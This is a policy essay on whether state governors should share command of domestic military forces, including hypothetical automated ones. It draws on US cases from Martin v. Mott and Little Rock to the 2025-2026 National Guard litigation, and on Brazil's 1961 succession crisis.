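Madison had no quick way to override this, so the militia stayed under the governors' command. According to a USGenNet history unsympathetic to the governors, when the British threatened New England, James Monroe, then running the War Department, declined to pay Massachusetts and Connecticut for their militia because they had refused to put it under federal orders. The governors' veto was easier to defend in 1812, when the war was largely a plan to invade Canada, than in 1814, when the two states had to defend their own coast.

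The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Massachusetts theory in *Martin v. Mott* (1827), although the president and governor were on the same side in that case. In August 1814, Jacob Mott, a private in New York, ignored a call-up that the state's governor had issued at the president's request. A court-martial fined him $96 in 1818, more than three years after the war ended. A deputy marshal named Martin seized some of Mott's goods to cover the fine, and Mott sued to get them back. He argued, among many other things, that nobody had shown an invasion was threatening when the president called up the militia.

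Justice Joseph Story answered that the decision "belongs exclusively to the President" and binds everyone else. His opinion, which Justia reproduces, rests partly on the wording of a 1795 statute that let the president call out as many militia as he judged necessary and send his orders to whichever militia officers he chose. New York's supreme court had read the statute the same way during the war, in Judge Ambrose Spencer's 1814 opinion in *Vanderheyden v. Young*.

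Story also argued that if a general may question whether the danger is real, so may every private, and the enemy could land while they debated it. He added that the president's evidence might be too secret to show them. The Massachusetts justices had assumed that everyone would see an invasion coming, but Story was thinking of threats that only the president knows about. Anyone who wants a governor to approve the use of automated forces has to answer his point about secrecy, since a governor cannot sensibly approve an order without being allowed to see the reasons for it.

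Story spent only a few sentences on abuse. He thought frequent elections and a watchful Congress would be enough to prevent it. Those checks would work poorly against a president who used troops to interfere with an election or keep Congress from meeting.

Lawyers still disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Claire Finkelstein (2025), in *Protecting the Integrity of the National Guard*, reads it as suggesting that courts cannot review a president's order under the Insurrection Act at all. She contrasts it with *Sterling v. Constantin*, a 1932 case in which the Supreme Court reviewed a Texas governor's use of troops. Because that suit was against state officials, she considers it an open question whether courts can review a president's use of troops.

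### Little Rock, 1957

By 1957 the federal courts had approved a plan for nine Black students to enter Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas. On September 2, the day before school opened, Governor Orval Faubus called out part of the Guard, saying he expected violence. *The Road to Little Rock*, a chapter of the Army's official history of its domestic deployments, does not settle whether he believed this or wanted segregationist votes for a third term. The FBI found no real evidence of a threat, and an assistant attorney general called the governor's claim "a hoax perpetrated for political reasons."

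On the morning of September 3, 270 Guard members surrounded the school with unloaded rifles and ammunition at hand. That evening Faubus ordered them to keep Black students out, and the next day they turned the students away. One of the students, fifteen-year-old Elizabeth Eckford, had come alone. She walked a block through a mob of about 300 people and tried several times to get through the soldiers' line. The soldiers could have refused Faubus's order, but they obeyed it and kept her out.

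President Dwight Eisenhower spent three weeks trying to avoid using force. He met Faubus on September 14 and urged him to change the Guard's orders so that the students could enter. Faubus seemed to agree but did not change the orders. On September 20 a federal judge, Ronald Davies, ordered Faubus and two Guard officers to stop obstructing the plan. Faubus complied by withdrawing the Guard from the school, four days before Eisenhower took command of its soldiers.

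The withdrawal left the city police to deal with the crowd. On Monday, September 23, about 1,000 people gathered, and some attacked Black reporters. The police got the students in unseen, but officials sent them home around noon, after three classes. Eisenhower issued a proclamation that day ordering the crowd to disperse. The next morning Little Rock's mayor, Woodrow Mann, telegraphed him for troops. The mayor's request had no legal force, and Eisenhower had already decided to send them.

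At 12:22 p.m. Eastern time on September 24, Eisenhower signed the order that put the Arkansas Guard under federal command. The order (National Archives, *Executive Order 10730*) let the secretary of defense call up as much of the Guard as he wanted and also use regular forces. About two hours later he called up all of it, more than 10,000 people in 125 units. Army planners had expected to call up only a few units, but Eisenhower wanted to leave Faubus with none. About 1,000 paratroopers from the 101st Airborne Division began landing that afternoon, and by five the next morning they had surrounded the school. Twenty-two of them walked the nine students through the front door.

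The transfer of the Guard depended on people's cooperation at each step. Faubus refused to pass on the president's call. His adjutant general, Sherman Clinger, hesitated, then issued the order to his units himself by radio, television and telephone. Major General Edwin Walker, the Army's commander in Little Rock, had instructions to summon the soldiers directly if Clinger also refused. In the units Walker wanted first, 1,240 of the 1,586 members reported at once.

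The Army had not been sure that members of the Arkansas Guard would answer a federal call. In a survey that September, it found that 80 percent would do so if they did not have to enforce the court's order, 75 percent if they did, and 65 percent if they had to oppose other state forces, such as the police. These doubts were a main reason for sending paratroopers first.

The doubts were partly justified. On October 1 Walker put Guard members in charge inside the school. White students shoved, kicked and tripped the Black students, and the Guard members left most of the discipline to overstretched teachers. Two days later Walker returned the building to the 101st. Many Guard members privately sympathized with the segregationists, although according to the Army's history they often performed very well under their orders. Walker himself held extreme views. He told a newspaper editor that his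 post obliged him to help Communists in their campaign against segregation, but he carried out his orders.

Except for a small support group, the last paratroopers left on November 27, and a shrinking force of Guard members stayed into 1958. A governor's veto over Eisenhower's use of troops in Arkansas would have done obvious harm, because Faubus could have used it to keep the students out.

### Mississippi and Alabama

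Presidents used the same method against two more governors. In September 1962 Ross Barnett of Mississippi tried to stop James Meredith, a Black Air Force veteran, from enrolling at the state university. President John F. Kennedy federalized the Mississippi Guard, and the Guard helped regular troops end a riot that killed two people.

In June 1963 Governor George Wallace of Alabama stood in a doorway at the University of Alabama to block two Black students. President Kennedy federalized the Alabama Guard that day. That afternoon a Guard general who had been under Wallace's command until then told him to step aside, and he did. That September Wallace sent Guard members to keep Black children out of public schools. Kennedy federalized them again and sent them back to their armories.

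In the last case, in March 1965, Wallace did not use the Guard against anyone, but he declined to have the state pay for protecting civil rights marchers on the road from Selma to Montgomery, where state troopers had beaten them two weeks earlier. President Lyndon Johnson federalized the Guard to protect them. A governor with a veto could have left the marchers in danger by doing nothing.

### If Faubus had held a command share

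Any veto that let governors stop a lawless president would also have let Faubus stop Eisenhower, and Barnett and Wallace would surely have used it too. This is the main difficulty with giving governors a share in command, and I know of no wording that removes it.

These cases are better evidence of the harm a governor's veto could do than of the good, though. A veto would have kept students out of school, but no president in these cases tried to use the Guard to seize power or stay in office unlawfully, so they don't show whether a veto would prevent or deter such an attempt.

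A veto built into machines would also be harder to overcome than the one Faubus attempted. In 1957 control passed through a legal order that people accepted, so when Faubus refused to act, Clinger could act instead, and Walker was ready to act if Clinger would not. Suppose instead that the governor's share of command had been cryptographic, in effect one piece of a secret number, and that the order needed his piece. Unless the designers had given someone else a replacement, neither Clinger nor the president nor the Supreme Court could have supplied it. A judge could have jailed Faubus for contempt, but the students' schooling would have depended on how long he was willing to stay in jail.

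Eisenhower also had the 101st Airborne, which answered to no governor. He would have lost that option if the regular Army had consisted of machines that needed a governor's share of command to operate. An army that still had human infantry could have sent them in without that share.

On the other hand, Faubus blockaded the school with troops he commanded, whereas a share in command only lets its holder block an order. If Arkansas's own forces had also needed federal approval, he could not have sent them to the school on September 2. Designers could give governors a veto over federal machines without giving them machines of their own. Even then, Faubus could have let the mob keep the students out and blocked anyone from sending help.

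### The 2006 law and its repeal

After Wallace, open conflict over federalization became rare. Major General Timothy Lowenberg, Washington State's adjutant general, told the Senate in 2007 that in every use of the Insurrection Act over the previous 40 years, including in Los Angeles in 1992, the president had acted at the governor's request (*Testimony of Major General Timothy Lowenberg*). Lowenberg was also speaking for the association of his counterparts in other states.

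After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Louisiana's governor refused to give President George W. Bush command of her Guard. In 2006 the House passed a provision that would have let a president federalize the Guard without governors' consent in any serious disaster, natural or man-made. *Sponsor Statement for CS HJR 11(STA)*, by the Alaska legislator Bob Roses, reprinted the governors' protests. Fifty-one governors, who must have included at least one from a territory, wrote to Congress that August to oppose the provision, arguing that they were in the best position to coordinate a disaster response and that the existing system worked.

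They had allies from both parties in the Senate. *Senate's Guard Caucus Leaders Send Letter To Leadership Opposing Bill Riders* (2006), from the office of Senator Kit Bond, announced a joint appeal by Bond, a Missouri Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat. The appeal failed. Negotiators reconciling the House and Senate bills dropped the House provision but replaced it with a broader one, section 1076, which amended the Insurrection Act. It allowed a president to use troops to restore public order after a natural disaster, an epidemic, a terrorist attack or an "other condition" if he decided that the state's authorities could not maintain order.

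The change mattered because the Insurrection Act is an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. Section 1076 let federalized troops enforce the law, whereas under the House version they could have cleared roads and handed out food but would have needed separate authority to police anyone. A president had to notify Congress but did not have to consult the governor. Both chambers passed the bill within two days of seeing the final text, and Lowenberg complained that nobody had held a hearing or admitted to writing the section. Supporters, including Senators John Warner and Edward Kennedy, said the section clarified the military's role in emergencies.

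The military quickly began planning for the new power. In March 2007 the defense secretary approved a plan that assumed the president would use it if he concluded that state or local officials could not or would not keep order. According to Lowenberg, the planners had not consulted the states, although they expected each state's Guard headquarters to draw up plans for its own takeover. In *Testimony*, Governor Mike Easley urged Congress on behalf of the National Governors Association to repeal the change, which he said made it unclear who commands the Guard in an emergency.

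Congress repealed the law in the next defense act, which Bush signed on January 28, 2008. The law had lasted about fifteen months, and no president had used it. *Congress Quietly Repeals Martial Law Provision* (2008) attributes the repeal to Leahy and the governors' united opposition. The governors were just as united against the Space Force transfer in 2024, but they lost. It probably helped in 2008 that the military had not come to depend on the law.

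Lowenberg's testimony also comes close to proposing a governor's share in military command. The adjutants general wanted governors to control any domestic use of military force in their states, even by regular troops, except when the force was repelling an attack or invasion or when a governor used the Guard to resist a lawful federal order. Lowenberg cited the civil rights cases of 1957 to 1965 for the second exception, so the states' own military leaders accepted that Faubus should have lost his dispute with the president.

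Their second exception is narrower than it looks, because it would have covered Little Rock only until September 20, while Guard members were blocking the school door. By September 24 Faubus had withdrawn them, and a mob was obstructing the court's orders instead. He could have argued that the exception no longer applied and that Eisenhower needed his consent to send the 101st. Eisenhower faced a similar evasion in October, when Faubus promised that the orders would not be obstructed "by me." Eisenhower noticed the last two words and kept the troops in place. A workable exception would have to cover governors who stand aside as well as those who resist, and someone other than the president or the governor would have to decide when it applied.

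### Washington, June 2020

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man in custody, protests spread to Washington, and the Trump administration asked governors to send Guard members there. The requests were made under section 502(f), so governors could refuse. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organization, counts 15 governors who were asked. According to the Brennan Center, 11 states sent troops.

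The four states that refused were Virginia, New York, Pennsylvania and Delaware, all with Democratic governors (CNN, 2020). They mostly said they needed their troops at home, but two also distrusted the mission. Delaware's governor thought the White House's language could provoke more unrest. Virginia's governor, Ralph Northam, learned that his soldiers would answer to the attorney general instead of Washington's mayor, Muriel Bowser, who had not asked for them. Federal officers had just cleared demonstrators from a park near the White House, and the president had then walked to a church and posed with a Bible. Northam said he would not send Virginia's Guard "for a photo op," according to Alan Suderman's *How governors are responding to Trump's request to send National Guard troops* (2020).

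New York's refusal took effect at once. The Pentagon had expected the state's soldiers to move on the night of June 1, but they stayed home when the state withdrew permission. Governor Andrew Cuomo apparently didn't make the decision himself. One of his advisers said that agency officials had turned down the request, which was for 200 people, without involving the governor. Cuomo told reporters he didn't know of any request but would have refused one.

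Some governors used their consent to limit what the troops would do. New Jersey's governor, the only Democrat known to have sent troops by June 2, said his were there to protect federal buildings and monuments. Maryland sent 116, compared with the 1,000 Tennessee promised, and a spokesman said Maryland's troops would have no law enforcement role.

The refusals kept four states' soldiers out of a mission their leaders distrusted but did not stop it. The Department of Defense (2020) told Congress that about 3,800 Guard members had come from other states. Hughes (2020), in *More than 4,000 Guard members on duty in DC*, counted about 1,200 more from the District's own Guard, which the president commands. Each veto had little effect on the total because any willing governor could replace the troops an unwilling one withheld. Bowser publicly objected to the deployment but had no veto, just as Mann's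 plea for troops in 1957 had carried no legal weight.

Even if all 15 governors had refused, the president would still have had regular soldiers. The Pentagon had moved about 1,700 of them to bases in Maryland and Virginia, where they waited outside the city until they began going home on June 5.

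## What did the deployments of 2025 and 2026 show?

In 2025 President Donald Trump took command of Guard members in California, Oregon and Illinois against the wishes of their governors, who could not refuse. All three states sued, and courts eventually ruled for each of them, though the final ruling for California came long after the troops had gone home. In Washington, D.C., where other states' governors had agreed to supply soldiers, the deployment more than doubled in size and was still going on in November 2026.

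| City | Call-up | Guard members | Did the local governor agree? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | June 7, 2025 | About 4,000 from California | No | Troops left in December 2025; an appeals court ruled the call-up unlawful in October 2026 |
| Washington | August 11, 2025 | Over 2,000 at first, about 5,000 at the peak in 2026 | The District has no governor; its attorney general sued | Continuing, with an appeal undecided in early November 2026 |
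| Portland | September 28, 2025 | 200 from Oregon | No | A judge barred it permanently in November 2025 |
| Chicago | October 4, 2025 | 300 from Illinois, then up to 400 from Texas | No | The Supreme Court left a ban in place in December 2025 |

The deployments to Memphis and New Orleans caused less conflict between the president and the states because the governors of Tennessee and Louisiana cooperated. Governor Bill Lee agreed to Trump's request to use the Guard in Memphis, and Tennessee soldiers began patrolling there in October 2025 under Lee's command. Local officials sued Lee, and a state judge ruled in November that Tennessee law did not let him use the Guard this way. The patrols continued while the state appealed. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, had asked for troops, and 350 Guard members went to New Orleans at the end of December.

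### Los Angeles

Immigration raids in Los Angeles set off protests on June 6, 2025, and some protesters threw rocks and other objects at federal officers. The next day Trump ordered 2,000 members of the California Guard into federal service for 60 days under section 12406, the statute on invasion, rebellion and the execution of federal law. The Pentagon soon added 2,000 more Guard members and about 700 Marines. Governor Gavin Newsom had not asked for any of them. Even a statutory veto over the Guard would have given him no say over the Marines.

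California sued on June 9. Three days later Judge Charles Breyer, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that the call-up did not meet the statute's conditions and ordered Trump to return the Guard to Newsom. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order the same day. On June 19 a three-judge panel of that court unanimously let Trump keep control of the Guard while the appeal continued.

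The government had argued, partly from the 1827 ruling in *Martin v. Mott*, that no court could review the president's decision. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) but still deferred heavily to the president. Under its test, a judge asks only whether he made a "colorable assessment of the facts and law within a 'range of honest judgment,'" not whether he was right. "Colorable" means roughly "plausible," and "range of honest judgment" comes from *Sterling v. Constantin*, the 1932 case about a Texas governor's use of troops.

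The judges thought Trump had probably met the legal test. Protesters had attacked officers and damaged federal property, so he could honestly have concluded that he was "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. At that point both sides took "regular forces" to mean civilian law enforcement.

Newsom also relied on the statute's requirement that orders go "through the governors." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent the order to California's adjutant general, who issued it without Newsom's approval. The judges found that this probably met the requirement, because state law let the adjutant general act in the governor's name. They added that even if Hegseth had skipped a required step, Newsom "had no power to veto or countermand" the order. They noted that Congress had required a governor's consent in section 12301(d) but not in section 12406.

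California's adjutant general worked for Newsom, yet his signature counted as the governor's whether or not Newsom agreed. Eisenhower got control of the Arkansas Guard in a similar way in 1957, through Governor Faubus's adjutant general. This would matter for a command share, because if the governor's office holds the share and a subordinate can use it, a president may only need to persuade the subordinate.

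Most of the 4,000 went home during the summer, but the government extended the 60-day order for the rest. On September 2, after a three-day trial, Breyer ruled that the troops had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by controlling crowds and setting up perimeters and traffic blockades. The Ninth Circuit suspended that ruling too. In October it declined to have a larger panel reconsider the June decision, over a dissent by Judge Ronald Gould.

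By December about 300 soldiers were still in federal service. Judge Breyer again ordered Trump to return them to Newsom's command, rejecting the government's claim that courts could not review an extension of a call-up (Northern District of California, 2025). On December 12 the Ninth Circuit let part of his order take effect. The troops had to leave Los Angeles by the following Monday (Michigan Public, 2025), but they remained under the president's command. Newsom got them back only after December 31, when the Ninth Circuit lifted its suspension of the rest of the order because the government was no longer asking for it.

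### Portland and Chicago

In Oregon, Trump called up 200 Guard members for 60 days to protect an immigration building in Portland. Judge Karin Immergut, whom he had appointed in his first term, blocked the call-up on October 4. She found that the protests had been small and mostly calm in the weeks before it. The administration then sent about 200 members of the California Guard, whom it already controlled, to Oregon. Neither Newsom nor Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, had agreed. On the night of October 5, Immergut barred the administration from deploying Guard troops from any state to Oregon.

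On October 20, a Ninth Circuit panel applied the lenient test from June in *Oregon v. Trump* (2025) and found, by two votes to one, that Trump had probably acted lawfully. Judge Ryan Nelson, in the majority, would have held that courts could not review Trump's decision at all. Judge Susan Graber dissented. The court soon canceled the panel's order by voting to rehear the case before a larger panel. After a trial, Immergut permanently barred the deployment on November 7.

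Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois Guard on October 4, over Governor JB Pritzker's objection, to protect immigration officers and their buildings around Chicago. The next day the Pentagon called up as many as 400 members of the Texas Guard, and about 200 went to an Army training center in Elwood, southwest of the city. Governor Greg Abbott said he had fully authorized the call-up, though two years earlier, in *Abbott v. Biden*, he had sought to limit the president's power over the same Guard.

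Judge April Perry barred the deployment on October 9. A week later the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, let the soldiers remain in federal service but kept the ban on deploying them. It found "insufficient evidence" that protests had seriously impeded federal officers. The federal government took the case to the Supreme Court on October 17.

### Trump v. Illinois

On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to leave Perry's ban in place while the lawsuit continued. The decision depended on the meaning of "regular forces." According to *Trump v. Illinois*, an analysis in the national security law journal Just Security, Perry was the only judge in the earlier proceedings to conclude that the phrase meant the full-time military. Neither side was arguing for that reading when the case reached the Supreme Court. The Court asked both sides to address it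 after Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, filed a brief supporting it.

Six justices agreed with Perry's reading of the words. Five of them reasoned that the statute lets a president call up the Guard only if he cannot execute the laws with the military, so it probably applies only where the military could lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids soldiers to execute the laws, and Trump had not invoked a statutory exception such as the Insurrection Act.

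He relied instead on what he said was every president's constitutional power to use troops to protect federal employees and property. The Justice Department has long maintained that such protection does not count as executing the laws, so the Posse Comitatus Act does not forbid it. The five justices answered that if protecting a building is not executing the laws, then a statute about executing the laws cannot authorize a call-up for that purpose. Describing the mission as executing the laws would not have helped the government, because the Posse Comitatus Act would then have applied.

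Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but would have ruled only that Trump had not yet determined that he was unable to execute the laws with the military, as opposed to civilian officers. A president could make that determination and try again.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the Court had decided the case on an argument that Illinois had not made in the lower courts. He also accepted that the president has inherent constitutional power to protect federal officers, and did not see how the Posse Comitatus Act could limit it. Just Security calls this a basic error, because the Court held in the 1952 steel seizure case that Congress can limit a president's constitutional powers when it acts within its own powers.

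Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately and would have lifted the ban based on the limited record before the Court. But he wanted a fuller argument about when, if ever, the Constitution allows the government to use professional soldiers for domestic law enforcement. An answer could restrict presidents much more than the majority did.

Kavanaugh noticed that the ruling may lead a president to send the full-time military first, because he can call up the Guard only if he cannot manage with the full-time military. That order made sense in 1908, when Congress wrote this part of the statute, because people considered the militia undisciplined and the regular Army more reliable. Now it seems backward. The government itself told the Court that regular soldiers were poorly suited to the streets of Chicago because their main job is to win wars.

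*Trump v. Illinois* protects governors' command of the Guard but gives them no say over the Army or any armed machines it might own. Only the Posse Comitatus Act would limit the use of those machines at home, and the Insurrection Act would still provide an exception. Just Security argues that Trump would find that exception awkward to use after insisting that protective work is not law enforcement, but the ruling does not prevent him from trying.

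After the decision, Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. He also promised to "come back, perhaps in a much different and stronger form."

### The Ninth Circuit changes its answer

The Los Angeles appeal continued after the deployment ended. *Trump v. Illinois* had weakened the Ninth Circuit's reason for siding with the president in June 2025, so the main remaining issue was his claim that the protests were a rebellion or threatened to become one. On October 23, 2026, the court ruled 2 to 1 that the call-up was unlawful. Judge Jennifer Sung, who had also taken part in the 2025 decision, wrote that the government had made neither of the "required threshold showings," according to MyNewsLA's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump's National Guard Deployment to LA Was Unlawful* (2026).

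The judges reached this result without a stricter test. A statement from the California governor's office, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), quotes their finding that the rebellion claim fell outside the "range of honest judgment." The ruling took 16 months, but it shows that deference to the president has a limit.

In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, law professor Ilya Somin (2026) welcomed the court's narrow definition of rebellion and limited deference. He acknowledged that the ruling would have little immediate effect because the troops had left months before. The ruling should matter more the next time a president describes a protest as a rebellion, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind.

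Judge Mark Bennett, a Trump appointee, dissented on procedural grounds. He thought the court should not have ruled on an appeal that the government wanted to drop. This objection is reasonable, since courts normally avoid deciding disputes that have ended. But if the government can always drop its appeal, it can use a doubtful power for months and avoid an appeals court ruling against it. Dropping this appeal would have left Breyer's decision in place, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

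### How long the courts took

The first two weeks went at exactly the same speed in California and Illinois.

| Days after the call-up | Los Angeles | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Breyer orders the Guard returned; the appeals court suspends his order | Perry bars the deployment |
| 12 | The appeals court lets the president keep and use the troops | The appeals court lets him keep the troops but not use them |
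| 80 | | The Supreme Court leaves the ban in place |
| 186 | Breyer again orders the Guard returned | |
| 188 | The appeals court says the troops must leave the city but stay under federal command | |
| 207 | The appeals court lifts the rest of its suspension | |
| 503 | The appeals court rules the call-up unlawful | |

Both states won in a trial court within five days, but the interim orders that followed had opposite effects. The Supreme Court took 67 of the 80 days in the Illinois case, but Perry's ban protected the state in the meantime. The president kept his troops in Los Angeles for six months while judges considered whether he was allowed to do so.

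Any scheme that lets a court settle a dispute between a president and a governor needs a rule for whether the machines can operate until the court decides. If they can, a president who needs them for only a week has little reason to worry about losing the case. If they can't, a governor could delay a lawful mission for as long as the case lasts.

### Troops on loan in Washington

Trump ordered the District of Columbia's Guard onto the streets on August 11, 2025, saying he wanted to reduce crime. He also told the defense secretary to arrange with governors for more troops. Within a month, more than 2,300 Guard members from eight states and the District were patrolling the city, Newsday reported. In November, a gunman shot two Guard members from West Virginia near the White House, killing one.

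The National Guard deployment in Washington reached about 5,000 soldiers in the summer of 2026, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). The soldiers have supported arrest operations, patrolled neighborhoods and picked up litter. In July the administration extended the mission to the end of Trump's term in January 2029, so it would last nearly three and a half years.

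The soldiers from other states are in Title 32 status. The legal basis for their mission is section 502(f), which allows "operations or missions" that the president or the defense secretary requests. The District sued in September 2025, arguing that this clause covers only duties similar to drills and training, since the rest of the section deals with training.

Judge Jia Cobb ruled for the District on November 20 in *DC v. Trump* (2025). She read section 502(f) as a way for the federal government to request missions that state law already authorizes. In her view, state law did not authorize soldiers from South Carolina to patrol Washington unless the District had asked for them under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement among states to help each other. She also found that the president could not use the District's own Guard for crime control as he saw fit. She delayed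 her order by 21 days to let the government appeal, and the order never took effect.

On December 17, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit suspended the lower court's order in *District of Columbia v. Trump* (2025). Judge Patricia Millett explained why section 502(f) probably covers more than training. The section refers to "training or other duty," and "other duty" would add nothing if it meant only training. The clause on presidential requests also omits the word "training," while the neighboring clause covers "training operations and training missions." Congress added both clauses in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, to let the Guard carry out a wider range of missions.

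Millett also explained that this reading protects the states because the president can only make a request. Each governor has to consider the mission, check that state law allows it, and agree. Anyone who thinks a governor broke state law by agreeing would have to sue that governor. Nobody disputed that every governor involved had agreed.

This makes the lending governor's consent a real condition, but it does nothing for the people who live where the troops are going. South Carolina, West Virginia and 22 other states supported the deployment in court, while Maryland and 21 others opposed it. The opposing states' *Multistate Amicus Brief* (2025) warned that the president was claiming a power to send unlimited numbers of Guard members "for seemingly any reason and without any judicial review."

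The appeals judges did not decide who actually commands the troops that governors sent to the District. The District says federal officers do, and Newsday described the whole force as under the command of the secretary of the Army. If that is correct, governors have little real command over their troops once they arrive. The judges also did not decide whether the patrols are law enforcement that the Posse Comitatus Act forbids.

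At a fuller hearing on October 14, 2026, the appeals court judges began by asking whether a president's authority to deploy the National Guard in DC had any limits, according to Arab News' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump’s DC National Guard deployment* (2026). They had not ruled by November 5, 451 days after the deployment began.

That day Brooke Pinto, a member of the District's council, asked the newly elected governors of five states to bring home their 628 soldiers, according to Blair (2026) in *Brooke Pinto calls on 5 incoming governors to withdraw 628 National Guard*. Governors who order their troops to a Title 32 mission can presumably order them back, so voters in those states may have more influence over the patrols than voters in Washington. But 628 is only about an eighth of the summer's peak, and other governors could send replacements, as they did in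 June 2020.

### Could a president send borrowed troops into an unwilling state?

Cobb had worried that the government's reading of section 502(f) would let a president send one state's Guard into another over the second state's objection, without federalizing the troops. That would avoid both limits described earlier, because the soldiers would remain under a governor friendly to the president and the Posse Comitatus Act would not apply to them.

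The appeals judges agreed that using an outside Guard for law enforcement in a state that had not consented would be "constitutionally troubling." They cited the *Federalist*, in which Alexander Hamilton dismissed the idea as absurd. The government denied claiming any such power and called Cobb's example a strawman. The judges ruled for Trump because the District is a federal territory, not a sovereign state.

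Michigan Public connected this remark with the administration's attempts to send outside troops to Oregon and Illinois. The connection is loose, because those troops were federalized and the judges were discussing soldiers who are not in federal service. A federalized Texas Guard soldier in Chicago is legally a member of the U.S. Army, and the president can send her to any state for a lawful mission.

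State laws that bar outside troops have the same gap if, like Washington State's, they exempt troops whom the president has mobilized. A similar law in Illinois would not have kept out the Texas troops. These laws would be useful against a Title 32 mission from a neighboring state, and the appeals judges' remark suggests that courts might enforce them. Texas has one too, so Abbott could object to soldiers from Illinois on the same ground that Pritzker would use against Texas troops.

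### The readiness memo

While these cases were in court, the Pentagon was preparing the Guard in every state for more work of this kind. An executive order of August 25, 2025 required the defense secretary to ensure that each state's Guard was trained and available to help quell civil disturbances. On October 8, Major General Ronald Burkett, the National Guard Bureau's director of operations, signed a memo requiring most states to prepare 500 members and the smallest states fewer, for a total of 23,500 by January 1, 2026. The bureau would supply trainers and crowd-control equipment.

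These forces could be useful to governors, who remain in command of them and sometimes face riots. Governors would have had little ground for refusing anyway, because Congress sets the rules for training the Guard and pays for nearly all of it. But the president can federalize the same soldiers under the Insurrection Act, even if the governor who trained them objects.

Machines would make this kind of preparation easier to overlook. Riot training takes soldiers away from their jobs for days, and journalists learned of Burkett's memo within weeks. A software update that gave a state's drones the same ability might go unnoticed, and the governor might not know about it unless the law required someone to tell her.

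### What the governors contributed

The governors mattered mainly because their states could sue. A court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which means roughly that the defendant has injured them in a way the court can remedy. A state that loses command of its Guard has a clear injury, while residents who object to soldiers on their streets usually find it harder to show one.

The District's position was weaker. In a separate opinion in the December case, Judge Neomi Rao doubted that the District could sue the president over an injury to its sovereignty, since it is not a state. California Insider's *Appeals Court Allows Trump’s National Guard Deployment in DC, for Now* quotes her as calling such a suit "unprecedented."

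This protection comes from the states more than from their governors. The plaintiffs in the Oregon case were the state and the city of Portland, and attorneys general handled the lawsuits. The protection also depends partly on whose forces the president uses. If he sent federal machines that had never belonged to a state, the state could not complain that he had taken its Guard. It would have to argue that he was intruding on its right to police itself, as Illinois did about the Texas Guard troops.

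No governor could block an order when the president gave it. A veto over his own Guard would have let Newsom keep 4,000 soldiers out of Los Angeles in June 2025, though Trump could still have used the Marines. The same veto would have helped Pritzker less, because Abbott was willing to send Texas Guard soldiers in place of the 300 from Illinois. To keep troops out of Chicago, Pritzker would have needed a veto over any force the president wanted to use in Illinois.

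## What has happened in other countries where regional leaders controlled armed forces?

Regional leaders have used their own troops to defend elected governments and to help overthrow them. Brazil's state governors did both within three years. Prussia's ministers let the German government take over their police in 1932 without armed resistance. Ethiopia's regions built forces that fought in a civil war.

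These leaders commanded whole forces and could deploy them on their own orders, which is much more power than a share in military command would give a governor. Bosnia and present-day Germany have rules closer to shared command, but Bosnia's army is small and Germany has never tested its rule.

| Place | What regional leaders held | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 1961 | State military police | One governor helped defeat an attempt to block a president's succession, and another supported the attempt |
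| Brazil, 1964 | State military police | Governors of seven states backed a successful coup |
| Prussia, 1932 | Germany's largest police force | The national government took over the state without resistance |
| Ethiopia, 2020 to 2023 | Special forces with military weapons | Regional forces fought in a civil war, and dissolving them set off another conflict |
| Bosnia, since 2006 | One vote of three over a joint army | One member kept army helicopters from fighting fires |
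| Germany, since 1968 | A joint power to end a domestic deployment | Never used |

### Brazil, 1961 and 1964

President Jânio Quadros resigned on August 25, 1961. His vice president, João Goulart, was next in line but was abroad after leading a trade mission to China. The ministers of war, the navy and the air force considered him too close to communism and declared that he should not return. The president of the Chamber of Deputies became acting president, though *A Legalidade Traída* (Ferreira, 1997) describes him as a front for a military junta.

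Leonel Brizola, the governor of Rio Grande do Sul in the far south, belonged to Goulart's party and commanded the Military Brigade, a state force of about 13,000 people with military training. After the federal government shut down three radio stations for broadcasting his manifestos, Brizola's police seized a fourth and moved its studio into the governor's palace. Two hundred members of the brigade guarded the transmitters, and about 150 other stations joined the network. By the night of August 30, some 45,000 people had volunteered to help resist the ministers.

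The brigade would probably have lost a battle with the federal Third Army, which was stationed in the south and had 40,000 soldiers, armored units and the country's most powerful artillery. On the morning of August 28, the state's radio monitors picked up orders from the war minister to bomb the palace. Two generals later denied that the order existed, but the Third Army's commander, General José Machado Lopes, said five people had witnessed it.

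Lopes had told Brizola three days earlier that he was a soldier and would stay with the army. He came to the palace, past a crowd that Ferreira puts at 100,000, and agreed that Goulart should take office. If Lopes had obeyed the minister, he would have had to fight some of his own troops as well as the brigade, because two of his division commanders already supported Goulart. When the minister dismissed him, Lopes announced that he would arrest his replacement if the man entered the state. Brizola's brigade then joined the Third Army under Lopes's command.

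Lower ranks refused too. At an air base near the state capital, sergeants joined hands around the jets to keep the pilots out, let the air out of the tires and removed the weapons. Sergeants at a second base cut wires in the aircraft and set up machine guns at the end of the runway in case the pilots tried to take off. Congress then worked out a compromise that moved much of the president's power to a prime minister, and Goulart took office on September 7.

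The brigade mainly protected Brizola while federal soldiers decided what to do. Henrique Lott, a retired marshal in Rio de Janeiro, had also called for Goulart to take office, but he had no troops, and the war minister had him arrested within two days. Brizola stayed free and kept broadcasting. But federal soldiers' refusal to attack probably did more to settle the crisis, and automated forces would remove the possibility of such a refusal. If the Third Army had consisted of machines that obeyed the war minister, the brigade might have delayed him by only a few hours.

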